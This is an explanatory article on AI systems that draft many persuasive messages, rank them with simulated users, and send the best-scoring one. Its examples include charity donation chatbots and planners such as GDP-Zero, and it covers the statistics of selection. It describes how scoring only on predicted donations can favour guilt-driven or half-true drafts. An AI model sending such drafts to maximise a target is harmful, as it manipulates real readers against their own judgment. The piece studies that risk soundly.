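# Testing candidate messages on simulated users before sending them to real people

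## What it means to try a message on a simulated user first

An AI system can test a message before sending it by writing several versions, using a model of the reader to estimate how that person would react to each, and sending only the one with the best predicted reaction. Marketers and campaigners have long tested messages on real people, but here the test audience is a computer model.

A charity might use a chatbot to ask people for money. A donor types that she already gives to a local hospice and is not sure she can afford more. The chatbot drafts sixteen replies. One thanks her and suggests a small sum, another explains what five pounds buys in a refugee camp, and another asks about the hospice. A model of the donor scores each reply, for example by estimating the probability that she donates after reading it. The chatbot sends her only the reply with the highest score.

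The procedure has three steps: generate, score, and send. Each of the sixteen drafts is a candidate message. The model that stands in for the donor is a simulated user, usually a language model (a program trained on a lot of text to produce more of it) instructed to react as a certain person would. The scorer is whatever ranks the candidates. It can be a simulated user, a language model that only judges which draft is more persuasive, or a reward model, which learns from recorded outcomes, such as past conversations and the donation that followed each, to predict how well a reply will achieve its goal.

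Two older methods use real people instead. In an A/B test, a platform shows different versions of a message to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. A bandit test shifts users towards the better versions while the test is running. Both methods send the losing versions to some real readers, which a simulated test avoids.

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) presents a working chatbot that asks people to donate to Save the Children. Before it replies, the program has ChatGPT simulate the next few turns of the conversation, playing both sides. It then adds a question about donating to the simulated conversation and has ChatGPT answer it several times as the potential donor.

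### Unequal effort

People do this in their heads when they plan how to ask for a pay rise and imagine how their boss would react to different wordings. The Rational Speech Act model, a formal account of how speakers choose their words, describes something similar. The speaker scores each possible utterance by how much probability a rational listener, on hearing it, would give to what the speaker has in mind. Suppose two friends both wear glasses and one of them also wears a hat. To refer to the friend with the hat, "the one in the hat" scores higher than "the one in glasses" because it leaves the listener in no doubt. The speaker in this model aims to be understood, whereas a fundraiser's scorer ranks drafts by whether they bring in donations, so clarity counts only as far as it helps with that.

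The more obvious differences from human rehearsal are number, speed and memory. *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2023) starts from human rehearsal and describes a program that compares candidates "at a scale previously unthinkable to human decision-makers". In the paper's worked example, a chief executive has thirty seconds on television to sell a new phone. The program asks a language model for advice, some of it deliberately unorthodox (announce a one-day sale, with a further 50% off for the first hundred customers). It writes three candidates for each combination of advice, then has simulated audiences, such as media outlets, compare the candidates two at a time. Sixteen candidates would make 120 pairs for each audience, more than an executive would compare in her head.

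Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, timed AI systems against elite competitive debaters in text conversations. The debaters took about 95 seconds over a 54-word reply, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and came after less than a second. At that pace, a system could write and discard dozens of drafts while a debater finished one. But scoring the drafts also takes time. The search that Yu and colleagues built took 36 seconds for ten simulations and 740 seconds for fifty. Few donors would wait twelve minutes for a chat reply, though the delay would hardly matter for an email.

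The comparison is more mixed for memory. A person who rehearses draws on her own experience and on advice from people she knows, and Liu and colleagues point out that both are biased samples. A language model draws on text by a huge number of people, and the software around it can keep every draft and score. But they also cite evidence that language models show more uniform opinions than people do, so simulated donors may vary less than real ones. A donor's old friend may also remember things about the donor that nobody wrote down.

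The donor sees only the version she is sent. She can weigh its argument and check its facts, but she cannot tell how many versions the sender discarded, or that the sender chose this one because a model predicted that someone like her would give in to it. A polished speech at least looks rehearsed, while a chat reply looks the same whether it is a first draft or was selected from ten thousand versions.

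### The gain from selection

All that effort may buy very little. If the sixteen drafts are about equally good, or if the simulated donor ranks them no better than chance would, the chosen reply does no more than any of the others. The quantity to measure is therefore the gain from selection:

gain from selection = effect of the chosen candidate − effect of an average candidate from the same writer

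Both effects are on real people. The largest possible gain depends on how much the drafts really differ and how accurately the scorer ranks them. A short formula describes this relation.

This gain is separate from the AI's persuasiveness without any selection, which can be considerable. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser ask them to donate part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person, while the AI, which was instructed to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves, raised 21.3 pence more.

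Their experiments on political attitudes suggest where such an advantage comes from. The AI outperformed debaters who had trained against it, by 4.1 percentage points on a 0 to 100 agreement scale. When the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, the advantage fell to zero. They attribute the advantage to the volume of information the AI delivers, an explanation that doesn't depend on a scorer.

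Suppose adding a simulated donor to the fundraising system increased the amount raised from 21.3 pence to a hypothetical 23. The gain from selection would be 1.7 pence, so a report that credited the rehearsal with all 23 would exaggerate its contribution more than tenfold. Even with a strong writer, the gain may be small, because the drafts may all be good in much the same way, leaving the scorer little to choose between.

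Knowing the individual brings a separate benefit. A simulated donor based on the real donor's age, giving history and earlier messages adds information to the choice, but the chatbot could have used that information to write a single draft without a scorer. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* describes the effect of personalisation and targeting as contested so far and, if anything, small. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, also cite studies in which fitting messages to people's profiles brought only a limited advantage. Selection can work without knowledge of the individual, because a sender can pick the draft that scores best with a typical reader and send it to everybody.

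To isolate the gain from the scorer, an experimenter has to keep everything else the same. The same writer produces the candidates for both groups, with the same instructions and the same facts about the reader. The scorer picks the message for one group, and a random draw picks it for the other. Ideally the same reader would receive both messages, but the first would affect the reaction to the second, so the experimenter has to assign readers to the groups at random. The gain is the difference in what the two groups then do. A better prompt for one group would spoil the comparison, as would a donor profile that only the scorer can see.

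An experiment by Yu and colleagues comes fairly close. They collected ratings from 40 crowdworkers who talked to the chatbot with the search and 35 who talked to ChatGPT without it. The average probability of donating was 0.79 with the search and 0.73 without. Standard deviations were near 0.38 in both groups, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, which is larger than the 0.06 difference. The result is therefore about equally consistent with a useful gain and with no gain. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of choosing between drafts, because the search picks a conversational strategy before a wording, which changes what ChatGPT writes as well as which draft is chosen.

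Yu and colleagues also had ChatGPT judge the replies, and it chose those produced by the search in up to 59% of comparisons. They warn that ChatGPT may favour dialogue it generated itself. Even an unbiased judge's preference would only be another score and would not show what real donors do.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The same three steps work for any goal that a scorer can estimate. They could help a clinic find the reminder that gets the most patients to their appointments, or a fraudster find the email that extracts the most passwords. Persuasion can also be welcome. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that many people willingly pay for it, for example in weight-loss programmes and educational coaching.

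Published definitions distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how a message influences its reader. Jones and Bergen define persuasion as influencing people through their own thinking and decision-making, in a way they could in principle resist. Rational persuasion does this openly, with reasons, evidence and sound argument. Manipulation does it covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, and deception is manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly define manipulative output as output that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. They also quote an older definition by Susser and colleagues, which requires the influence to be both intentional and hidden.

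On these definitions, a hidden rehearsal is probably not manipulation in itself. The donor does not know about the fifteen discarded drafts, but that does not make a true and relevant fact in the chosen draft any less true or relevant. The difficulty is that if drafts are scored only on the predicted donation, one that works through guilt and a half-truth will win whenever the simulated donor responds to it more strongly than to the honest ones. The sender may never have intended that, or even noticed it. Such a case fits Susser's definition awkwardly, because the search has found a weakness that nobody was trying to target.

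A little evidence suggests that selection need not drift toward manipulation. Yu and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to rate how manipulative the chatbot was on a scale from 1 to 5. The version with the search averaged 2.29, against 2.96 for plain ChatGPT, a gap of about two standard errors. But the groups were small, and people tend to miss covert manipulation when asked about it. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound research on the benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about his body.

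### Early forms of the worry

The idea of testing messages on a simulated public is much older than language models. Ed Greenfield founded a company called Simulmatics, and the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led its research. For the 1960 American presidential election, the company sorted voters into 480 types and political issues into 52 clusters. An extract from Jill Lepore's history of the company on the website Bunk describes the result as a simulated electorate that could be used to predict how each segment would respond to any move by a candidate. According to History News Network, the founders' larger ambition was to simulate every human mind and then direct it with targeted messages. The public learned of this "People Machine" just after Kennedy's victory. Spicer (2020), in *The People Machine*, writes that almost everyone condemned it as an unfair and perhaps sinister advantage.

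Advertisers were interested all the same. Broadcasting Telecasting (1963) reported on Media-Mix, a Simulmatics service that compared campaign plans on a computer-simulated audience. It also described planned experiments for the chemical company Du Pont. For radio, Simulmatics had measured ratings in 58 of its 98 sample counties and estimated the other 40. Spicer doubts that Simulmatics's conclusions were much use for changing anyone's behaviour.

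Simulmatics also had no machine to write the messages, so people had to think up every move they wanted to test. By 2020 the company Persado was selling software that suggested variations of a marketing text and tested how well they worked. Fortune (2020) quoted a description of it as "creative in the sense that it can be exhaustive" and reported ethical concerns about such persuasive technology. A language model can both write the messages and simulate the reader.

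Warnings about that combination grew more specific within two years. Burtell and Woodside (2023) wrote in general terms that AI could shift the balance of persuasive power. In *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, Chaudhary and Penn (May 2024) singled out influence that a system first tries on a simulated proxy of the user. They discussed "silicon subjects", language models that stand in for individuals, and "silicon societies", which stand in for whole populations. They cited Cicero, Meta's program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level, as a proof of concept. Floridi (2024), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "hypersuasion" for the broader power of AI to steer people's choices through personalisation and prediction.

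Jones and Bergen stated the commercial version of the warning most plainly at the end of that year, writing that firms could simulate consumers, cheaply test many different messages on them and use the most effective. They were not sure that language models would change much. Advertisers and campaigners have refined their craft for generations, so a model may add little to the best messages that people already write, and the efforts of rival campaigns may cancel out. The warning also depends on simulated consumers ranking messages roughly as real ones do, which only tests with real readers can check.

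## How candidates are generated, scored and chosen

### Writing drafts that differ

If the charity chatbot's sixteen drafts are near-copies, even a perfect scorer can't find one much better than the rest. A language model tends to write near-copies when a program sends it the same request sixteen times. The model writes by giving each possible next word a probability, then picking one at random, weighted by those probabilities. For most requests the probabilities favour one approach, such as thanking the donor and suggesting a small sum, so the drafts differ in phrasing but follow the same plan. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely words more common, but raising it too far produces mistakes rather than new ideas.

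Liu and colleagues noticed this lack of variety in GPT-4's candidates, so their program gives the model different advice for different drafts. It uses three ordinary pieces of advice and one unorthodox one, either alone or in pairs. This makes ten sets of advice, and the model writes three drafts for each, giving thirty candidates. In an early trial with three pieces of advice per message, GPT-4 tried to fit them all in, and the messages became long and disjointed.

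Yu and colleagues' chatbot varies the strategy first, then the wording. It chooses from seven dialogue acts, including a logical appeal, an emotional appeal, a question about what the donor already knows, and a direct request for money. The researchers left out acts such as telling a personal story, because a chatbot has none to tell. To decide which acts to focus on, the program prompts ChatGPT fifteen times for what a persuader should do next and counts the answers. It adds one to every count, so an act that never appears in the answers still gets a probability of 1 in 22.

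A sender can also divide the writing among several language models, whose different training gives them different habits. This makes the drafts more varied, but it also makes it harder to measure how much the scorer helps. Suppose eight drafts come from a model whose drafts raise 21 pence on average, and eight from a model whose drafts raise 15 pence. The average across all sixteen is 18 pence, so a scorer that could only recognise the better model's drafts, and picked one of them at random, would show an average gain of 3 pence from selection. The sender could get the same gain by dropping the weaker model.

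### Scoring the drafts

The simplest scorer is a single language model that rates each draft, for example from 1 to 10. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested such ratings on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds. Each test paired a successful reply with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion. When five language models rated the replies without seeing the original post, the successful reply got the higher rating in 54% to 57% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Adding the post raised this to between 59% and 62%. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

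Ratings also produce ties, because a judge with ten numbers to choose from gives many similar drafts a 7. One remedy is to ask for a reaction many times and average the results. Yu and colleagues sample ten answers from the simulated donor and score each on a five-step scale, from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation, with 0.5 for a positive reaction without a promise.

The numbers on that scale can decide which draft wins. Suppose draft A gets ten positive reactions without a promise, while draft B gets six donations and four refusals. On Yu's scale, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.2. *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later dialogue planner, gives a positive inclination only 0.1 in donation conversations, so A scores 0.1, B still scores 0.2, and B wins. A charity that wants donations today would probably prefer the second scale, but one that hopes to write to the same people next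 year might not.

A message with many readers needs more than one simulated user. Liu and colleagues have the language model list the audiences that matter, write a question for each, and give each a weight. For a new phone, the model might ask media outlets which presentation would make them cover it more. The program then adds up the weighted verdicts. This works badly when one audience can block the message. After a plane crash, a statement that grieving families like could outscore the others even though the regulator would forbid it. The airline could prevent this by giving the simulated regulator a veto.

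Panel members also need to differ from one another. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) describes software that creates simulated people from the demographics and political views of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. The simulated people can answer separately or discuss each other's answers. In three experiments, people from the intended audience chose text shaped by a simulated focus group over a model's unaided text in 75% of trials. But the simulated panels helped write the text, so the figure doesn't show how much a panel helps when it only chooses among finished drafts.

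Averaging a panel's scores reduces only the errors that its members do not share. If the errors of any two members have correlation r, the error variance of a k-member average is r + (1 − r)/k times that of a single member. When r is 0.5, averaging ten members reduces the variance to 55% of a single member's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 50%. Simulated people that run on the same language model probably share many errors, so a large panel may be little better than a small one.

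Pairwise comparison is another way to avoid ties. The judge sees two drafts and is asked which is better. Liu and colleagues chose this method because language models often fail to distinguish close candidates when rating them one at a time. Each draft gets one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and the draft with the most points is chosen.

The order of the two drafts can badly distort the result. When Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT two identical replies, it chose the one labelled A 95% of the time. Labruna and colleagues found the opposite bias in four other models, which picked the successful Reddit reply in 78% to 85% of pairs when it came second, but in only 31% to 38% when it came first. With the order randomised, accuracy was 56% to 60%. Liu and colleagues found no such bias in GPT-4, so it seems to depend on the model and the wording of the request. Randomising the order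 stops the bias from favouring any one draft, but position can still decide individual verdicts. Asking in both orders and counting a contradiction as a tie is more informative, but takes twice as many queries.

Once trained on recorded outcomes, a reward model can score a new draft in one quick pass, without generating text. Hackenburg and colleagues trained such a model on attitude change in real conversations. Labruna and colleagues built a much smaller one. A language model first rates each Reddit reply for its use of six rhetorical strategies, such as justification, distraction and attacks on reputation. A small neural network, trained on 2,746 pairs of replies with known winners, then combines the ratings. With OpenAI's o3 as the rater, this method reached 64.5% accuracy, the best result in the study, compared with 60.6% for a plain average of the six ratings.

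They also trained the network to predict how much people gave in recorded donation conversations. Its typical error was 4.63, compared with 102 and 152 for language models asked directly in two different ways. Much of this difference may come from the network having learned how large donations usually are. A low error on amounts does not show that a scorer can correctly rank sixteen drafts for the same donor, which it must do to choose between them.

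### Comparisons, knockouts and noisy judges

The cost of choosing depends mostly on how many times the program has to call the scorer.

| Method | Calls for N candidates | 16 candidates | 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each candidate | N | 16 | 30 |
| Single elimination | N − 1 | 15 | 29 |
| Compare all pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 120 | 435 |

Panels and repeats multiply these figures. Liu and colleagues compared all 435 pairs three times, using 1,305 calls for each simulated audience. In 2023 that cost about $15 and took two to four hours with one GPT-4 account. A program with enough computing capacity can compare all the pairs at once, whereas a knockout among sixteen drafts needs four rounds, run one after another.

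Single elimination pairs the drafts, discards the losers and repeats until one remains. A field experiment on Reddit used this method to choose its replies. One wrong verdict is enough to eliminate the best draft. Suppose four replies to the hospice donor would raise 24, 20, 16 and 12 pence, and a judge picks the better of any two 70% of the time. The 24-pence reply has a 30% chance of losing in the first round, even if it faces the 12-pence one. Its chance of winning both rounds is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. With sixteen drafts, the best one has to win four rounds, and its chance falls to 24%.

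With four drafts and the same judge, comparing all pairs and breaking ties at random puts the best draft first 49% of the time, the same as in the knockout, but takes six calls instead of three. The best draft can lose once and still finish first, but weaker drafts also gain wins from the judge's mistakes. A better use of extra calls here is to repeat each knockout comparison three times and take the majority, which takes nine calls and raises the chance of finding the best draft to 61%.

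This arithmetic assumes that the judge is equally accurate for every pair and errs at random. Real judges are more accurate when the gap is wide, which favours comparing all pairs, because each draft is then also compared with some that are easy to tell apart from it. Repeating a comparison also doesn't correct a fixed preference. Yu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's verdicts on persuasiveness correlated with the length of the reply (r = 0.29). If length misleads a judge, it will do so in the same direction all three times.

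### Planning several turns ahead

The reply that scores best now may be a poor choice in a longer conversation. Asking the hospice donor for five pounds could bring in a little money at once, while asking about the hospice might lead to a larger gift three messages later. To compare these options, a program has to simulate the turns that follow. It cannot simulate every possibility, because seven acts over five turns make 16,807 sequences, each of which can be worded in many ways. Liu and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations with beam search, which keeps only the few best branches after every few turns.

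Yu and colleagues instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through programs that play Go. Their system, GDP-Zero, grows a tree in which each branch is a sequence of dialogue acts. Every simulation starts from the donor's latest real message and moves down the tree, at each point choosing the act with the highest value of

Q + c × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this act)

Here Q is the act's average result so far, and c sets how strongly the search favors acts it has tried less often. They used c = 1. Suppose the program has made 25 visits: nine to a logical appeal, one to an emotional appeal and three to each of the other five acts. If the logical appeal averages 0.3, its value is 0.3 + 5/10, or 0.8. If the emotional appeal averages 0.1, its value is 0.1 + 5/2, or 2.6. No average can exceed 1, so the other five acts can reach at most 1 + 5/4, or 2.25. The program tries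 the emotional appeal next, because one visit is too little to rule it out.

In GDP-Zero, ChatGPT writes both sides' lines as each simulation moves down the tree. When the simulation reaches a point that the tree does not yet cover, the program adds the possible next acts and estimates the donor's willingness to give from the ten sampled answers. It then uses that estimate to update the average score of every act along the path. After the last simulation, it picks the act with the most visits. By then it has usually written up to three replies for that act, and it sends the one whose simulated continuations scored best.

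With ChatGPT as judge, GDP-Zero's replies improved slowly with more search. They won about 51% of comparisons with plain ChatGPT at five or ten simulations, 53% at twenty and 59% at fifty. Giving untried acts a starting value of 0.25 instead of 0 raised the win rate at ten simulations to 58%, in a twentieth of the time that fifty simulations took. A starting value of 0.5 gave only 53%, so either the method is sensitive to this setting or some of the differences are noise.

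The search seemed most useful with reluctant donors. GDP-Zero's replies won 71% of comparisons after a negative reaction from the donor and 59% after a positive one. In live conversations, GDP-Zero asked for money less often than ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often in the next five. Looking ahead should produce this pattern, because a simulated donor who is asked too early tends to refuse.

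### Why errors accumulate

Each simulated answer affects the ones after it, so errors carry forward. If the simulated donor says she has always wanted to help refugees, and the real donor would never say that, every later turn on that branch builds on the mistake. If each exchange has a 90% chance of going roughly as it would in reality, the whole simulation has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of still being roughly right after five exchanges, and a 35% chance after ten. The score at the end of a long branch may therefore be based on a conversation that would never take place.

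GDP-Zero reduces this problem by storing only the acts in its tree, not the exact words. Each time the search returns to a branch, it can write new lines or reuse one of up to three earlier versions, so one odd answer does not determine everything that follows. Yu and colleagues tested this design, called open-loop search, by comparing GDP-Zero's replies, with and without it, to replies people had written in recorded conversations. ChatGPT chose GDP-Zero's reply 91% of the time with open-loop search and 88% without it. When Codex, an older model, wrote the replies, the figures were 45% and 39%.

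Fresh answers average out random errors, but they do not help if the simulated donor is always too agreeable. In practice, the damage is limited because the program sends only one reply before it hears from the real donor again. It can then discard the simulated future and search again from what she actually said. An email campaign that plans five messages in advance gets no such correction.

### What later planners added

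*A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner, NRPA-GD, that doesn't use a search tree. It keeps a weight for each dialogue act and simulates complete conversations, choosing acts with higher weights more often. A successful conversation scores 1 point minus 0.001 for each turn, so quicker successes score higher. After each attempt, the planner makes the acts in the best conversation so far more likely. If an act has probability P, its weight rises by α(1 − P), where α is the step size, and every other act's weight falls by α times its own probability. With seven equally likely acts and α = 1, one update raises an act's probability from 14% to 31%.

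The weights do not record at what point in a conversation an act worked, so a question that works only as an opening becomes more likely at every turn. NRPA-GD still did well on the usual measure. On donation conversations, a ChatGPT judge preferred it to plain ChatGPT in 69% of comparisons, and NRPA-GD took 239 seconds to run. GDP-Zero reached 59% in 636 seconds. A two-level version of NRPA-GD, which repeats the whole procedure and passes on the improved weights, reached 77% in 1,039 seconds. The human annotators compared only the one-level and two-level versions, so they did not test the advantage over ChatGPT.

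UP-NRPA, the successor from 2026, gives each simulated donor a portrait of personality traits and a decision-making style. The donors also resist, for example by questioning the charity's credibility or promising to give later. The success rate rose from 75% to 97.5% as the number of search rounds increased from 5 to 20. But the planner's search uses the same portrait that drives the simulated donor, and the same language model plays both sides, so the planner is tested on almost the same donor it searched against. A real donor comes with no such portrait. A search that helps against one simulated user also may not help against another. Wang and colleagues list GDP-Zero with a success rate of 33% on this task, below the 47% for simple prompting.

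Other work makes the simulated person's concerns harder to discover. *DiPS* (2026) presents a system that selects dialogue policies for persuading residents to evacuate. Its simulated residents reveal their main concerns gradually over conversations of up to fifteen turns, which gives a planner reason to ask questions before arguing. GPT-4o-mini played both the operator and the resident and judged whether the resident agreed to leave, though human annotators also checked the outcomes.

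### Searching for each reply or training in advance

All these planners do their work while the reader waits, but a company can instead do it beforehand. It can generate many replies to thousands of past conversations, score them all, and train the writer on the winners until it tends to produce similar replies on its first attempt. It can also use reinforcement learning, in which the writer sends replies to simulated users and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Each reply then costs about as much as an ordinary one. If a search adds 2 pence of computing to every reply and training costs £10,000, training becomes cheaper after 500,000 replies.

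Search is easier to adapt to a new charity or a new kind of donor because it needs only a new description, while a trained planner may need new data and another round of training. Good training examples can also be scarce. Yu and colleagues trained models to predict which act a human persuader would use next, and the best were right only 18% to 25% of the time. They attribute this partly to persuaders using different strategies, so the records contain no single right answer.

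Simulated users can supply more training data, but a writing model trained on them learns their faults. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) lists three such faults: bias, behaviour that drifts during a conversation, and sensitivity to the wording of the instructions. Its simulated users follow an agenda meant to keep them realistic. A sender who finds a fault in a search system can replace the scorer the same day, but a trained writing model keeps the faults it learned until someone retrains it.

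Some systems combine the two. Wang and colleagues describe DPDP, a 2024 planner that uses a quick trained policy in familiar situations and tree search in difficult ones. In simulated haggling over second-hand goods, the trained policy alone closed 74% of deals and the search closed 97%. The search closed more deals by accepting worse prices. The buyer's average share of the gap between the two sides' target prices was 41% with the trained policy and 27% with the search, even though failed deals counted as zero.

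Training also changes what the gain from selection measures. Suppose an untrained writer's average draft raises 21 pence and the best of sixteen raises 23. After the writer is trained on such winning drafts, its average draft might raise 23 pence, and choosing the best of sixteen new ones might add only half a penny. An experimenter who compared the chosen reply with a random draft from the trained writer would measure only that half penny and miss the 2 pence gained by training on earlier winners.

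## How much choosing the best of many can gain in theory

In the simplest statistical model, the gain from selection is the product of three numbers:

gain from selection = ρ × σ × e(N)

The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the real effects within one set of drafts. The ranking accuracy, ρ, is the correlation within that set between the scores and the real effects, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that guesses at random. The value e(N) is the average of the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

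The model assumes that scores and real effects are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and the average real effect at a given score rises linearly with that score. If a draft scores z standard deviations above its set's average, its real effect is on average ρσz above the set's average. The program picks the draft with the highest z. If the drafts are independent, their z values are N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the highest averages e(N). Replacing z with e(N) gives the formula, ρσe(N).

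To calculate e(N), *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral, which for the highest draw becomes

e(N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Any of the N draws could be the highest. A draw at x is the highest if the other N − 1 all fall below it, which has probability Φ(x)^(N−1). The integral has no exact solution for general N, so *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists numerical values up to N = 200 and compares approximations for larger N.

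The table applies the formula to a campaign in which the drafts' effects on attitudes have a spread of 2 percentage points (pp). The values of σ and ρ are hypothetical.

| Candidates | e(N) | Gain if ρ = 0.4 | Gain if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.3 pp | 2.6 pp |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.4 pp | 2.8 pp |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.5 pp | 3.0 pp |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.6 pp | 3.3 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.0 pp | 4.0 pp |
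| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.6 pp | 5.2 pp |

These gains are averages over many sets of drafts. With sixteen drafts and ρ = 0.4, the chosen draft is worse than an average one a little more than one time in five.

### Why more candidates add so little

Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 takes about 62 times as much writing and scoring, but at ρ = 0.4 it adds only 1.2 pp, because very good drafts are rare under a bell curve. About 1 draft in 44 is more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, 1 in 741 is more than 3 above, and about 1 in 32,000 is more than 4 above. Each additional standard deviation takes a larger multiple of the effort than the one before.

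The chance of a draw above x shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). The highest of N draws tends to lie near the point where N times this chance is about 1, and solving for x gives √(2 ln N). This value is also a strict upper limit on e(N), as a short proof shows. For any positive t, e^(t × highest draw) is at most the sum of e^(t × draw) over all N draws, because the highest draw is one of them. Each term averages e^(t²/2), so the sum averages N × e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that e(N) is at most (ln N)/t + t/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). For 16 draws the limit is 2.35, well above the true value of 1.77. For 1,000 draws the limit is 3.72 and the true value is 3.24.

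### Better scoring or more drafts

Doubling ρ doubles the gain at any number of candidates. For the campaign, choosing the best of sixteen drafts gains 2.8 pp with a scorer whose ρ is 0.8. With a scorer whose ρ is 0.4, choosing from a thousand drafts gains less than that, and reaching 2.8 pp would take nearly 3,000.

With the same amount of computing, scoring each draft several times can sometimes gain more than scoring more drafts. Suppose each score is the real effect plus a random error. With σ = 2 pp and ρ = 0.4, the error has a standard deviation of about 4.6 pp. If the campaign scores each of its sixteen drafts ten times and averages the results, ρ rises to 0.81 and the gain to 2.9 pp. Using the same 160 calls to score 160 different drafts once each gains only 2.1 pp. Averaging helps here only because the errors are random. It would not remove a judge's fixed preference for long replies.

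The formula may make a small spread look less harmful than it is, because drafts that differ less are also harder to rank, so ρ falls along with σ. If σ falls from 2 pp to 1 pp and the scorer's errors stay the same size, ρ falls from 0.4 to 0.21, and the gain from sixteen drafts falls from 1.4 pp to 0.4 pp. Also, ρ describes a single set of drafts. A scorer may easily tell a good fundraising letter from a terrible one and still do little better than chance among sixteen competent replies to the same donor.

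### When the assumptions fail

Real effects may have heavier tails than a bell curve, with extreme values more common. Perhaps most drafts do about equally well, but one in several hundred contains an argument that changes many minds. Adding candidates would then help more than it does with normally distributed effects. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives an upper limit that grows like (ln N)^(1/θ), where θ is smaller for heavier tails (2 for a normal distribution, 1 for an exponential one). With a perfect scorer and exponentially distributed effects, the best of 16 drafts is on average 2.4σ better than an average draft, and the best of 1,000 is 6.5σ better. For normal effects, the figures are 1.8σ and 3.2σ.

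Effects can also have a ceiling. A reader who already agrees at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, and a donor with a £1 bonus can give at most £1. If effects are spread evenly between a lower and an upper limit, the best of 16 drafts is already 1.5σ above average, and more drafts can't raise it beyond 1.73σ.

The formula also assumes independent candidates, which a language model seldom produces. Suppose a thousand drafts follow only twenty different plans, and the wording makes no difference to the reader. There are then effectively twenty candidates, so e(N) is 1.87 instead of 3.24. Writing more paraphrases would raise the apparent N and the computing cost without improving the message.

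In a conversation, the gains from selecting successive replies may not simply add together. If selection adds 1.4 pp to one reply, selecting five replies could add much less than 7 pp, because the first good argument may already have persuaded the reader of the same point as the second. The total could also exceed 7 pp if the replies build on each other, as when an early question reveals the objection that a later reply answers. The formula covers only one choice from one set, so it doesn't determine which will happen.

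### The optimizer's curse

Even when selection picks a better message, the winning score overstates how much better it is. A message can come first because it is good or because the scorer overrated it, and usually both are true. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example, in which someone estimates the values of three options that are all truly worth zero. The estimates are correct on average and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

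The exaggeration shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because the best one then depends less on luck to score highest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and at 0.21 when they are 2 apart. Their original paper gave much lower figures, 0.22 and 0.05, because of an error in the simulation.

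For the campaign with σ = 2 pp and ρ = 0.4, the scores have a standard deviation of 5 pp, mostly because of error. The highest-scoring of sixteen drafts has an expected score 8.8 pp above the mean, but an expected real effect only 1.4 pp above the mean. With a thousand drafts, these figures rise to 16.2 pp and 2.6 pp. A campaign that treated the scores as real effects would expect about six times the gain it gets, and would think the extra drafts had added 7.4 pp when they had added 1.2 pp.

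The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average of the set. Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a second paper, from a year later, with a similar solution. In the normal model, the right correction multiplies the score's distance from the average by ρ², here 0.16, which reduces 8.8 pp to 1.4 pp.

If all the scores are equally noisy, this correction improves the forecast but doesn't change which draft ranks first. It can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose draft A scored 10 pp above average on a single try, while draft B averaged 4 pp above average over ten tries. After the correction, A's expected advantage is 1.6 pp and B's is 2.6 pp, so the campaign should send B.

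### How selection can make a message worse

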